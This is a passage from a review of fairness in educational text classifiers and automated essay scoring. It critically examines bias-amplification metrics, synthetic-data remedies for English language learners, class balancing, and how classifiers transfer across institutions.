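A positive value means that the gap between non-ELLs and ELLs is larger in the model's scores than in the human ones. (The original metric averages over the groups, so with two groups it would be half as large.)

The errors behind the value are easy to separate. For a group g, let FP_g be the share of all its answers that the model wrongly raises to the top score, and FN_g the share that deserve the top score but don't get it from the model. The human rate and the model's rate both include the answers that get the top score from both, so

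P(Y = 1 | g) = P(Y = 1, Ŷ = 1 | g) + FN_g,

P(Ŷ = 1 | g) = P(Y = 1, Ŷ = 1 | g) + FP_g.

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves FP_g − FN_g, the model's net change to the group's top-score rate. BiasAmp is this change for non-ELLs minus the change for ELLs, or

BiasAmp = (FP_N − FP_E) + (FN_E − FN_N).

The gap therefore widens when the model wrongly credits answers from non-ELLs more often, or wrongly rejects good answers from ELLs more often. An invented example shows how these errors can combine.

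| | Non-ELLs | ELLs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Top score from human raters | 200 | 40 |
| Deserving answers that the model misses | 30 | 14 |
| Answers that the model wrongly raises to the top score | 30 | 5 |
| Top score from the model | 200 | 31 |

The human gap is 0.160 and the model's gap is 0.169, so BiasAmp is 0.009. The false positives contribute 0.030 − 0.005 = 0.025, and the false negatives contribute 0.014 − 0.030 = −0.016.

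The contribution is negative even though the model misses 35% of the deserving ELL answers and only 15% of the deserving non-ELL answers. This happens because FN_g is a share of all the group's answers, and few ELL answers deserve the top score. Wang and colleagues argue that scarce data will produce both more false positives for non-ELLs and more false negatives for ELLs. With base rates this unequal, the false-negative half of that claim can fail even when the model misses a much larger share of the deserving ELL answers. A tiny BiasAmp can also coincide with a large difference in true positive rates, so papers should report both.

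BiasAmp can also conflict with equalised odds. The forum classifier in the earlier example satisfied equalised odds, but its BiasAmp was −0.08, because the gap between the groups was 0.20 in the staff labels and 0.12 in the classifier's flags. If a classifier makes any errors, it will shrink any gap in the labels when it satisfies equalised odds, and it will usually violate equalised odds when its BiasAmp is zero.

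Wang and Russakovsky warn that the BiasAmp metric treats the labels as correct. On a set of criminal risk scores, BiasAmp was close to zero at almost every threshold, even though false positive rates differed widely by race. They also found that BiasAmp can vary greatly between equally accurate training runs. Of 48 recent fairness papers they reviewed, 25 reported a fairness metric without error bars.

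### The BRIDGE experiment

Small datasets leave too few test examples to show reliably whether a method helps small groups. About 60% of the questions with around 200 ELL answers had ten or fewer top-scoring ELL answers, so a normal split would leave three or fewer for testing. Wang and colleagues therefore took five questions with about 200,000 answers each and made only the training data small. They set aside 15% of the answers for validation and 15% for testing, then trained on 1% of the rest, or about 1,400 answers per question.

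Each question had between 713 and 3,658 top-scoring ELL answers, which implies roughly 5 to 26 in each small training set and 107 to 549 in each test set. The researchers fine-tuned BERT to predict the score and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds, which control the chance elements of training.

Without any correction, the models' gaps in top-score rates were 3.4% to 9.0% wider than the human gaps on all five questions, and each increase was statistically significant (p < 0.01). BiasAmp ranged from 0.0073 to 0.0156. A typical value of 0.012 means the gap grew by about 12 students in every 1,000.

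The researchers then tried four ways of adding 20 top-scoring ELL answers to each training set:

- *Real answers* from the unused 99% of the training data, which a school with a small dataset wouldn't have.
- *Oversampling*, which repeats the few existing answers.
- *Paraphrasing*, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrites the existing answers.
- *BRIDGE*, in which GPT-4o takes the scientific content of a top-scoring non-ELL answer and rewrites it in the style of an ELL answer. A second model, trained to distinguish real answers from synthetic ones, then discards those that look artificial.

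The table gives the mean BiasAmp for each question, with the standard deviation over the ten runs.

| Question | Nothing added | Real answers | Oversampling | Paraphrasing | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0097 ± 0.0081 | 0.0025 ± 0.0093 | 0.0107 ± 0.0054 | 0.0082 ± 0.0094 | −0.0014 ± 0.0085 |
| 2 | 0.0132 ± 0.0039 | 0.0088 ± 0.0072 | 0.0121 ± 0.0038 | 0.0132 ± 0.0024 | 0.0097 ± 0.0056 |
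| 3 | 0.0073 ± 0.0066 | 0.0034 ± 0.0130 | 0.0036 ± 0.0111 | 0.0075 ± 0.0109 | 0.0031 ± 0.0080 |
| 4 | 0.0156 ± 0.0126 | 0.0170 ± 0.0092 | 0.0200 ± 0.0069 | 0.0223 ± 0.0069 | 0.0170 ± 0.0050 |
| 5 | 0.0135 ± 0.0102 | 0.0131 ± 0.0043 | 0.0119 ± 0.0054 | 0.0142 ± 0.0027 | 0.0050 ± 0.0087 |
| Mean | 0.0119 | 0.0090 | 0.0117 | 0.0131 | 0.0067 |

On average, BRIDGE removed a little under half of the amplification and real answers removed about a quarter. Oversampling made almost no difference, and paraphrasing made things slightly worse. Accuracy stayed within about a quarter of a percentage point of the uncorrected models. With BRIDGE, the model widened the gap in average scores by 0.0079 points instead of 0.0279 on question 1, and by 0.0009 instead of 0.0134 on question 5. These amounts are small on a scale from 0 to 2.

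### How strong is the evidence for BRIDGE?

The spreads overlap heavily. Wang and colleagues report significant improvements on questions 1 and 5. A calculation from the published means and standard deviations, treating the runs as independent, supports this for BiasAmp on question 1 (p ≈ 0.008) but not quite on question 5 (p ≈ 0.06). Pairing runs by seed could give smaller p-values. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether each seed also drew a new 1% sample. If all ten runs used the same 1,400 answers, the standard deviations leave out a major source of random variation, which is which few ELL answers a school happens to have.

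Neither BRIDGE nor real answers reduced BiasAmp on question 4, where it rose from 0.0156 to 0.0170 with both. Twenty more examples may be too few for that question, or scarcity may not be the main cause of its gap. This result also weakens the claim that synthetic answers are as good as real ones, because the real ones didn't help much on some questions.

It is also unclear what changed in the models. Adding 20 top-scoring answers to a training set with 199 ELL answers raises the share of top scores among ELLs from about 4% to 12%. A model could learn from this to give higher scores to any answer in an ELL style, including weak ones, and BiasAmp would fall even if the model were no better at recognising good science. Oversampling raises the share by the same amount and had little effect, which counts against this explanation, but that might be because repeated answers are easier to memorise.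 Separate true and false positive rates for ELLs would show whether the models improved, but the study reports only the combined BiasAmp.

The method depends on separating what a student knows from how the student writes. As evidence that this is possible, the researchers showed that a simple classifier could use BERT's internal representations to tell ELL answers from non-ELL answers with the same score, with an AUC of 0.794 to 0.830. They conclude that the difference must be style, since equal scores should mean equal content. But with only three score levels, two answers can earn a 1 for different ideas. If raters undervalue ELL writing, an ELL answer with a 1 may even contain better science than a non-ELL answer with a 1.

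Content and style may not separate in tests where language is part of what is being measured. Essays earn marks partly for sentence structure and word choice. Rewriting a top-scoring essay with a learner's typical errors and keeping its top score would put a wrong label into the training data.

### Does the problem disappear with 1,000 answers?

The results of an earlier study of the same test, by some of the same researchers, don't fully support the useful threshold it seems to give schools. In *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) concluded that scoring was unbiased on questions with about 30,000 or 1,000 ELL answers, but that there could be concerns with about 200.

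They fine-tuned BERT on several mixtures of answers to 21 questions, including the natural mixture, with about 15% of answers from ELLs, and a balanced one, with half from each group. To make the comparison fair, they limited each question's training sets to the number of ELL answers available for it. They then compared the average gap between non-ELLs and ELLs in the human scores with the gap in the models' scores. The table gives the medians across questions.

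| ELL answers per question | Questions | Human gap | Natural mixture | Balanced mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 30,000 | 6 | 0.539 | 0.543 | 0.540 |
| About 1,000 | 5 | 0.329 | 0.345 | 0.311 |
| About 200 | 10 | 0.490 | 0.466 | 0.373 |

With about 200 answers from English language learners (ELLs), training on the natural mixture reproduced the gap in human scores fairly well (p = 0.92). Training on the balanced mixture (p = 0.004) or on ELL answers alone shrank the gap instead of amplifying it.

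Guo and colleagues couldn't determine whether the smaller gap meant less bias against ELLs or lower scores for non-ELLs. An invented example shows how balancing the data could lower non-ELLs' scores. If 4% of ELL answers and 20% of non-ELL answers deserve the top score, a training set of 200 answers would contain about 35 top-scoring answers with the natural mixture, but only 24 with the balanced one. A model trained on the balanced set may give fewer top scores to everyone, which would affect non-ELLs more because more of their answers deserve the top score.

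The finding of no distortion with 1,000 ELL answers is weak because of the statistical test. The researchers used a signed-rank test, which checks whether the differences between human and machine gaps tend to go in one direction. With five questions there are only 32 possible patterns of direction, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The test could never have reached 0.05, however badly the models distorted the gap. With six questions, it could reach 0.05 only if all six gaps moved the same way. (The abstract gives ten questions for the largest group and six for the smallest. The published p-values fit the numbers in the table above, which come from the methods section.)

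The study also compared the models' accuracy on a mixed test set in which about 15% of answers came from English language learners (ELLs). It found a significant difference only for the questions with about 200 ELL answers. A model could score every ELL answer worse than another model does and still be more accurate overall, so this test measures general accuracy rather than bias.

The two studies are compatible. In the BRIDGE experiment, the uncorrected models widened the average score gap by 0.003 to 0.028 points. In the earlier study, the gaps in human scores on the ten questions with small datasets ranged from 0.29 to 0.76, and the models made large errors, so a test on those questions would probably miss a shift of 0.02. An average gap also contains little information about top-scoring ELLs. A natural mixture of 200 answers has about 30 from ELLs, of which perhaps one has the top score.

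Guo and colleagues recommend adequately sized datasets that reflect the real proportion of English language learners (ELLs). They expect language to matter less in science answers than in essays, partly because the answers are short and partly because diagrams and symbols can help students express themselves. But *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (2026) finds a language penalty in physics. The penalty depends on writing quality, which varies widely among both ELLs and non-ELLs, so comparing the two groups' averages could miss it.

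### Unequal counts and unequal difficulty

Even if each group has the same number of training texts, one group's texts can still be harder to classify. In *Leveraging Class Balancing Techniques to Alleviate Algorithmic Bias for Predictive Tasks*, Sha, Raković and colleagues (2022) measured both unequal counts, which they call distribution bias, and unequal difficulty, which they call hardness bias.

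Researchers measured the difficulty of each text by representing the texts as lists of numbers and finding each one's five nearest neighbours. If a relevant forum post has four irrelevant posts among its five neighbours, its difficulty is 4/5, or 0.8. They then compared the distributions of difficulty for men and women, using a score that is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Difficulty depends on the labels, so careless labelling of one group's posts would also make that group look difficult.

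They tested 11 balancing methods on three tasks. Two, predicting dropout and course results, use records of student activity. The third uses the Monash forum dataset, in which women wrote about 60% of the posts. The classifier was a neural network that took its input from BERT. They used the balancing methods, which add synthetic examples, remove existing ones or do both, to equalise the numbers of men and women in the training data. The table gives the forum results for seven of the methods.

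| Method | What it does | Difficulty gap | AUC | ABROCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.021 | 0.842 | 0.068 |
| ADASYN | Adds synthetic examples, mostly in difficult areas | 0.001 | 0.844 | 0.055 |
| K-means SMOTE | Adds synthetic examples within clusters | 0.008 | 0.843 | 0.058 |
| Tomek links | Removes examples that are too close to the smaller group | 0.026 | 0.831 | 0.060 |
| SMOTE with Tomek links | Adds, then removes | 0.014 | 0.840 | 0.064 |
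| SMOTE | Adds synthetic examples between existing ones | 0.015 | 0.833 | 0.069 |
| Borderline SMOTE | Adds synthetic examples near the boundary | 0.017 | 0.834 | 0.080 |
| Edited nearest neighbours | Removes examples that disagree with their neighbours | 0.030 | 0.831 | 0.084 |

Eight of the 11 methods lowered ABROCA on at least two of the three tasks, but only four lowered it on the forum posts. The paper's summary lists plain SMOTE among the methods that improved fairness on every task, but SMOTE's result on the forum posts was slightly worse than using no method.

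Reducing the difficulty gap seems to help, though not reliably. Three of the five methods that reduced it on the forum posts also lowered ABROCA, compared with one of the six that increased it (Tomek links). On this evidence, equalizing the numbers of men and women isn't enough, because methods that all aimed to do so produced ABROCA values from 0.055 to 0.084.

Sha and colleagues suggest that the forum dataset was too small for balancing to work well. As with the first-language groups, the test set was also too small to measure the effect well. The gender gap in AUC has a standard error of about 0.029, while the best method lowered ABROCA by only 0.013. Testing all the methods on the same posts cancels some of this error, but the ranking of the methods could easily change with another test set.

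### Will more examples help?

A group with a high error rate may need more data, or its texts may be hard to label consistently, in which case more data won't help much. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's expected error into three parts:

error = noise + misfit + variance.

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available information. Misfit (bias, in the statistical sense) is the error from using a type of model that can't represent the right rule for the group. Variance is the error from training on one particular sample rather than another, and it normally shrinks as the sample grows. The difference between two groups' errors is the sum of their differences in noise, misfit and variance.

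If noise differs between two groups, a model without extra information can have equal errors for both only by making unnecessary errors for at least one of them. In essay scoring, noise could come from raters who disagree more about one group's writing. Better labels or clearer instructions to raters would then help.

To find out how much of the error is variance, a developer can train on subsets of increasing size and plot each group's error. Chen and colleagues found that such curves tend to follow αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of examples from the group and δ is the error that remains no matter how large n gets. Suppose group A's error follows 2/√n + 0.08 and group B's follows 1/√n + 0.16. With 100 examples each, the errors are similar, at 0.28 and 0.26. With 1,600 each, they are 0.13 and 0.185. Collecting more texts would help group A, while for group B checking the labels is a better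 first step. In a very small dataset the curves will be too uncertain to extrapolate far, but even a rough curve shows whether a group's error is still falling.

The value of more examples also depends on the pre-trained model. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on medical images and online comments, varying one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% while keeping the total constant. For some groups, accuracy was the same whether the training data contained only their examples or none. For others, it was almost ten percentage points lower with none. The distance between groups in the pre-trained model's representations, among examples with the same label, predicted this effect better than a group's scarcity in the pre-training data or the model's initial accuracy on that group, neither of which was a reliable predictor.

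They also prove that if the separation between the groups is at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, changing the groups' shares of the training data can't change a group's accuracy by more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. The proof assumes that fine-tuning doesn't change the representations, but the pattern also held in experiments where fine-tuning did change them.

For the California answers, the AUC between ELL and non-ELL answers with the same score was 0.794 to 0.830. If the classifier's scores are normally distributed, this implies a separation of roughly 0.44 to 0.50. The limit then allows changes of 0.88 or more, so it doesn't rule out large changes. The experiments suggest that the share of ELL answers in the training data should matter here, but they didn't include student writing, so a developer would have to test whether it does.

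### Weights and synthetic answers

The cheapest remedy leaves the texts alone and gives scarce ones more weight in the loss. A common formula, which Stinar and Bosch, in *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models*, applied to Texas test data, sets the weight for each combination of group and label to

w = (N_group × N_label) / (N_all × N_group,label).

Suppose 280 of the 1,400 science answers have the top score, including seven of the 199 by ELLs. The formula gives each of those seven a weight of (199 × 280)/(1,400 × 7), or about 5.7. Together they count as about 40 answers, which is 20% of 199. In the weighted data, ELLs earn the top score as often as everyone else. This is demographic parity, and it is a reasonable aim only if the gap in the human scores shouldn't be there.

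This formula gave poor results when Stinar and Bosch applied it to models that predicted whether students would pass a test without using any text. The models were weak before reweighting, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.62. Afterward, the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, which is about as good as guessing. The two tree-based models became much fairer by the chosen metrics, but a model that guesses will do well on several of those.

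*Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (Fan and Yun, 2026), a study by two high-school authors, combined two essay collections and compared the scoring errors for highly rated essays by native speakers and by learners of English as a second language (ESL). Giving the learners' essays about 6.5 times as much weight narrowed the difference only slightly, from 0.103 to 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another method, which trained the model to represent essays with the same human score similarly, whoever wrote them, narrowed it to 0.062.

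The dataset wasn't small, with about 30,000 essays. About two-thirds of the learners' essays came from a collection that contained no native speakers, so some of the difference may be between the two collections rather than between the two groups of writers. But the weak effect of the weights is what one would expect from a large network, given Byrd and Lipton's results.

SMOTE, the best-known way of creating synthetic examples, picks a scarce example a and one of its nearest neighbours b from the same category, and adds a new point between them:

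new = a + r(b − a), with r a random number between 0 and 1.

For text, a and b are lists of numbers that each represent a whole answer. The new point doesn't correspond to any sentence, so no teacher can read it and check whether its label is correct.

Synthetic text is readable, but using it risks testing a model on the same kind of text it was trained on. In *Exploring Data Augmentation and Resampling Strategies for Transformer-Based Models*, Djagba, Haudek and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect 11 ideas in 1,466 high-school answers about electric charge. Only 57 answers explained the motion by energy alone, and only 19 combined energy with electric force. On the rarer idea, the first model was 98% accurate but found none of the real cases.

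The near-perfect results from adding synthetic answers seem to come from test data that also included synthetic answers, which are easy to recognise for a model trained on similar ones. For the idea with 57 cases, one method found 99.88% of the test cases and another found all of them. But a random fifth of the data should contain about 11 real cases, and no whole number out of 11 gives 99.88%. The results without added text do fit 11 real cases. Fine-tuning found nine of them, and SMOTE also found nine, with one more false alarm. Wang and colleagues kept synthetic answers out of the test data by testing every BRIDGE model on the same real answers.

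Djagba and colleagues compared rare ideas rather than groups of students. Mixing synthetic answers into the test set would be a worse problem in a fairness study, because the measured gap for English language learners would partly reflect how GPT-4o imitates them.

The labels on synthetic text also need checking. BRIDGE automatically gives every synthetic answer the top score, and its filter checks whether an answer looks real, not whether the science is still correct and complete after rewriting. On question 3, manual spot checks suggested that fewer of the synthetic answers were good. In *Calibrating Generative AI to Produce Realistic Essays for Data Augmentation* (Wolfe and Barber, 2026), human raters scored simulated versions of student essays and judged how realistic they were. Prompting the LLM to predict what comes next led to the closest agreement between raters and was among the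 best approaches for preserving the original essay's quality. A project that adds only 20 short answers could have two raters score all of them, mixed with real answers, without telling the raters which are synthetic.

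## Does a classifier trained on a narrow corpus stay fair elsewhere?

A corpus is narrow when its texts all come from one course, institution, essay question, language background or year. Many educational datasets are narrow in several of these ways. For example, the peer reviews that Wambsganss and colleagues used all came from one master's programme.

Training favors any feature that predicts the labels in the training texts, even one that predicts them nowhere else. Suppose most urgent posts in a programming course mention the "autograder", the software that marks the homework. A word-count model will give that word a large coefficient, which won't help it find urgent posts about library access in a history course. Essay scoring has the same problem. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2024) separates features that depend strongly on the essay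 question, such as particular words and essay length, from features that matter for any question, such as grammar errors and readability. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* cites a drop of 0.225 in QWK for scorers that had no training essays on the question they were scoring.

A classifier can lose accuracy at a new site without being unfair, but the loss becomes unfair if the cues it learned fail more often for one group than for another, or if the site uses the classifier on only some students' work.

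### What can change between training and use

A classifier can become less fair when it is used on posts by a different group of writers. For example, a university might train a forum classifier on posts by full-time campus students and then use it for an evening course. Campus students write "I can't submit and it's due tonight", while evening students, many of them posting from work, write "portal down again". Staff would call both posts urgent, so the label's meaning hasn't changed, but the training data contains few posts like the second. The classifier's true positive rate will probably fall for evening students, and for any group that is common among them.

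**How often each label occurs.** About 19% of Singhal's Pennsylvania posts needed some action, against 74% of the Indian ones. Take an invented classifier with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, and assume that posts of each kind read the same in both places. Its precision rises from 48% to 92%, but it misses about 15 posts in every 100 instead of 4. If this is the only change, each group's true and false positive rates stay where they were, so a classifier that satisfied equalised odds still does. Its probabilities are wrong, though. Bayes' theorem gives the correction:

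new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

Here the multiplier is (0.74/0.26)/(0.19/0.81), or about 12. If the model gives a post a probability of 0.10, the probability should be 0.57, but a threshold of 0.5 carried over from Pennsylvania would leave the post unflagged.

The same score can mean different things in different classrooms. A Grade 6 teacher gives full marks for "the water evaporated", while a Grade 9 teacher expects the answer to mention particles and gives the same words half marks. A model trained on the Grade 6 scores will be too generous in Grade 9, and training it on more Grade 6 data will make it more confident in those wrong scores. The same problem occurs within a single grade when two schools interpret one rubric differently.

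In practice, moving a classifier to a new setting usually combines these changes. The Indian posts differed from the Pennsylvania posts in their writers, mix of labels and coders, so a drop in accuracy on the Indian posts could come from any of the three.

### Narrow by question, or by kind of student

Yang and colleagues compared scorers trained on essays answering the same question they would mark with scorers trained only on other questions. They rebuilt nine published scoring methods and used 20,626 argumentative essays on 12 questions, written by American students in Grades 6 to 12. The question-specific models were 18% to 26% more accurate, depending on the measure. They were also more often biased by students' economic status, the characteristic on which bias appeared most often.

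A classifier trained on a narrow corpus can show a larger disparity even on data like its training data. One plausible reason is that essay length and topic vocabulary, which a question-specific model can exploit, vary with family income as well as with writing quality. But broader models may appear fairer partly because they are weaker. In Gardner and colleagues' MOOC study, Naive Bayes had the lowest ABROCA because it was a weaker model.

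In *AI Gender Bias, Disparities, and Fairness*, Latif, Zhai and Liu (2023) deliberately narrowed the training data. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on high-school students' answers to six science tasks, using answers from male students only, female students only, or both. For each model, they reported the equalised-odds gap, which is the larger of the gender differences in true and false positive rates, and the average score of male students minus that of female students. This score difference was −0.096 in the human scores.

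| Training answers | Number per task | Equalised-odds gap, BERT | Equalised-odds gap, GPT-3.5 | Score gap, BERT | Score gap, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both genders | 909 to 1,148 | 0.042 | 0.061 | −0.108 | −0.115 |
| Male students only | 342 to 364 | 0.107 | 0.076 | −0.074 | −0.121 |
| Female students only | 448 to 478 | 0.074 | 0.074 | −0.060 | −0.081 |

Mixed training gave the smallest equalised-odds gap for both models, but this may be because the mixed sets were two to three times as large (second column). A like-for-like comparison would have used the same number of answers for each condition. The test sets are also small, with about 230 answers per task. At that size, a model that treated both genders identically and was right about 80% of the time would show an average gap of about 0.04 in a single rate by chance. The mixed BERT model's gap is about that size, although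 it exceeds the 0.01 limit that Latif and colleagues set for a fair model. The advantage of mixed training for GPT-3.5 is small enough to be noise.

According to the abstract, single-gender training widened the score gap and mixed training narrowed it below the gap in human scores. But on average, three of the four single-gender models narrowed the gap, and both mixed models widened it slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. A narrower gap is also not necessarily fairer. If the human scores are right, a model that shrinks the gap is underrating female students, overrating male students, or both.

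Splitting the training data by first language more predictably leaves each scorer with less data. Loukina and colleagues trained separate scorers for six first languages, each on about 3,300 answers instead of nearly 20,000. These scorers removed the overall score differences between groups but doubled the conditional ones. Despite the smaller training sets, together they correlated with human scores about as well as the pooled scorer, at 0.72 against 0.71.

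The conditional differences grew because each separate model pulls its predictions towards its own group's average. German speakers averaged 3.35 on the four-point scale and Japanese speakers 2.29. Suppose each separate model explains half of the variation in its group's scores. A German speaker with a human score of 3 would get about 3.2 (3.35 + 0.5 × (3 − 3.35)), and a Japanese speaker with the same human score about 2.6 (2.29 + 0.5 × (3 − 2.29)). A pooled model that measured only proficiency would give both about 2.9. In a subset where every language had the same distribution of human scores, Loukina and colleagues found that first language explained 22% of the variance in the separate models' errors and 11% in the pooled model's.

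A pooled model trained on ordinary test data can also learn to score partly by first language. Testing companies sometimes use different versions of a test in different countries for security reasons, so a model can associate the vocabulary of one version with low scores only because weaker candidates took that version. Loukina and colleagues avoided this by using similar numbers of speakers of each language, all of whom took one of the same two versions.

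### Carrying a model to another university

Unlike these experiments, *Applying machine learning models in multi-institutional studies can generate bias* (Fussell, Sundstrom and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier at institutions other than the one it was trained on. A survey asked students in introductory physics labs whom they had talked to about the course material and what they had discussed. One team of coders labelled 1,216 answers from University 1, and the researchers fine-tuned BERT on them to detect two themes, small-group work and physics concepts. A year later, they ran the survey again at University 1 and at three other research universities. A second team hand-coded 40 to 91 of the new answers from each university.

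The researchers wanted to estimate how common a theme was, so they studied the error in the model's estimated share of answers. The error was systematic even at University 1, where the model was trained. When the model estimated that 40% of answers mentioned group work, the true share was about 28%, according to a line fitted to University 1's data. When it estimated that 30% mentioned concepts, the true share was about 55%. Such an error can be corrected if it is the same everywhere. To test this, the researchers drew many samples of 15 answers from each university and measured how far the errors fell from University 1's line. On this measure, a value near 1 means that sampling error can account for the distance.

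| University | Hand-coded answers | Misfit, group work | Misfit, concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.83 | too few answers |
| 3 | 62 | 2.17 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 91 | 5.47 | 4.44 |

The correction worked for group work at University 2 but failed at Universities 3 and 4, where the model generally overcounted group work and undercounted concepts by more than it did at the university where it was trained. Researchers who trusted the model would have concluded that students at University 4, a Hispanic-serving institution, discussed physics less than they did, and might have looked for the cause in the students themselves.

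Fussell and colleagues note that the year and the coding team had also changed since training. These changes can't by themselves explain the differences between universities, because the second team also coded the new answers from University 1 in the same year. They may explain why the concepts model fitted imperfectly even at University 1. A larger worry is that the samples of 15 overlap heavily, since they all come from the same few dozen answers. A handful of odd answers could move many points at once, so the misfit of 2.17 is much weaker evidence than the misfits above 4.

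Models with no local training data can also perform unevenly across institutions. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities using only written instructions. The highest QWK for agreement with human markers was 0.616 at Cambridge, 0.420 at Nottingham and 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan, and no single model or set of instructions was best at all three.

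The average error of the three models combined was 8.3 marks out of 100 at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge. All the models marked too close to the middle of the scale, so errors will be larger at a university with many very good or very weak assignments. But giving both universities the same mixture of grades removes only 0.4 of the 3.1-mark gap. The other 2.7 marks come from less accurate marking within the same grade bands. For work that human markers put in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The models marked Manchester Metropolitan's first-class assignments 13.8 marks too low on average, enough to turn a 72 into a 58.

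Something other than a narrow training set must explain the gap, perhaps the assignments, the students' writing or the local marking. Each assignment had only one agreed human mark, so noisier human marking at Manchester Metropolitan could account for part of it. Corsi and colleagues did not compare groups of students. But if a national body used one such automated marker for every university, students' marks would depend partly on where they studied.

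### A scorer with no clear group effects

The French proficiency scorers in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* are the best counter-evidence. Their training corpus had 27,683 essays on 852 questions, written by people who between them used 164 languages in daily life. The researchers balanced it across languages and the six proficiency levels, from A1 for beginners to C2. They tested the scorers on 961 new essays, chosen to match the mixture the exam receives and each scored by between 9 and 55 raters. The best scorer's QWK rose from 0.89 to 0.92, and the researchers found no bias by language, gender or type of task. They also found no substantial differences between versions of the exam in the original corpus.

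Some effects did appear among the 791 original essays on which two raters had differed by two levels, where language explained up to 20% of the variance in one scorer's squared errors. But only one of the ten models trained for each design showed such an effect, and each model scored only about 79 of these essays. With so few essays and so many comparisons, a few effects of this size are likely due to chance.

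This is good evidence that a scorer trained on a broad corpus generalizes well to new essays and a new mixture of levels. It doesn't test what Fussell and colleagues tested, because both sets of essays came from one exam with one scale. The group metrics can also miss bias against a small group. If 10 of the 961 essays came from speakers of one language and the scorer marked them half a level too low, language would explain only about 0.7% of the variance in its errors.

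The best scorer also appears to rely heavily on spelling errors to recognise beginners, and a few individual essays showed that this cue fails for some writers. One candidate typed "è" for almost every "e", perhaps because of a keyboard fault or an eyesight problem. Human raters put the essay at B1 or B2, but the model put it at A1. A comparison by gender or language wouldn't find candidates like this one.

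### What a new site can do with a small sample

Before using a classifier trained elsewhere, a site should have its own staff label a random sample of its texts without seeing the model's output. If they label 60 texts and disagree with the model on one in five, the 95% interval for the model's error in the overall rate extends about 11 percentage points each way. That is narrow enough to detect a 25-point undercount like the one for physics concepts, but not a 5-point one.

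Staff can also relabel about 40 of the texts that trained the model. If they agree with each other but often disagree with the original labels, the label means something different at their site, and they need new labels more than new texts. Fussell and colleagues suggest having the second team relabel all the training data, which takes more work.

If only the mixture of labels has changed, the site can estimate the new base rate from the model's flags:

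p = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the forum example, the classifier would flag 64.4% of the Indian posts, which gives (0.644 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.74. The formula fails if the error rates have changed too, which can be checked with the labelled sample.

A constant error is the easiest kind to fix. Corsi and colleagues used 153 assignments to estimate how far each model marked below the human markers. Adding 3.9 to each of Claude's marks cut its average error on the other assignments from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Stretching the marks to match the human spread raised QWK further but increased the average error to 7.6, because it also stretched the individual mistakes. If errors were as scattered as Claude's were at Manchester Metropolitan, an offset estimated from 60 assignments would be uncertain by about 2.5 marks either way. With only 15 assignments from one group, the uncertainty would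 be about 5 marks, so correcting each group separately would mostly add noise.

A small sample is also a poor basis for choosing between many options. Corsi and colleagues tried 27 sets of instructions with each model and found that, on average, how the sets ranked at one university was almost unrelated to how they ranked at another. They had only 27 to 87 assignments per university for this comparison and suspected that sampling noise was the cause.

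Retraining with local texts is the other remedy Fussell and colleagues propose. Sixty new answers added to the existing 1,216 would make up less than 5% of the training set, so they may change the model very little. They are probably more useful as a test set, at least until the site has a few hundred answers.

To check fairness, the site needs to plan the sample around the rare cases. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 posts. A random sample of 100 would contain about 90 unflagged posts, perhaps 15 of them from a minority group. The site could instead label 100 unflagged posts from each group, then scale the results up to each group's actual number of unflagged posts. The estimates would still be imprecise. If staff find 2 urgent posts among the 100, and the group has 900 unflagged posts, the classifier has missed somewhere between 5 and 63. The site should repeat the check when the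 course, the markers or the model changes. The French testing agency runs its scoring engine alongside human raters, partly because it constantly introduces new essay questions.

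## Are BERT-type models fairer than simpler classifiers?

A school that replaces a word-count classifier with a fine-tuned BERT usually gains some accuracy. That gain could plausibly benefit mainly the students whom the old classifier served badly, which would narrow the disparities, or mainly everyone else.

### What a pre-trained model brings with it

BERT turns a text into a list of 768 numbers, and a small classifier predicts the label from them. BERT learned to produce the numbers by filling in hidden words in Wikipedia articles and books. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so the classifier can handle wording that the labelled examples don't contain. Suppose a few hundred labelled posts include "the website won't load" but never the word "portal". A word-count model has no coefficient for "portal" and ignores it in "portal down again". BERT will probably give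 the two posts similar numbers, so the classifier can treat the second like the first. This should help most with groups that write differently from the students who supplied most of the labelled texts.

But Wikipedia and published books contain little learner English or dialect, so the vectors may be less reliable for students who write that way. *Bigger Data or Fairer Data?* (Sha, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites a hate-speech detection study in which texts in African American English were more likely to be misclassified than texts in standard English. The vectors can also contain clues to who wrote a text, and word associations irrelevant to the task.

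Older classifiers share some of these problems. Many use dictionaries and readability measures that researchers developed for standard English, so they also inherit assumptions, though different ones from those in BERT-type models.

### Six classifiers on the Monash forum posts

Sha and colleagues directly compared BERT-type models with simpler classifiers in their 2021 study of the 3,703 Monash posts. The task was to separate posts about course content, such as a question about regression, from other posts, such as a question about a deadline. A junior member of the teaching staff labelled the posts and two senior colleagues reviewed the labels.

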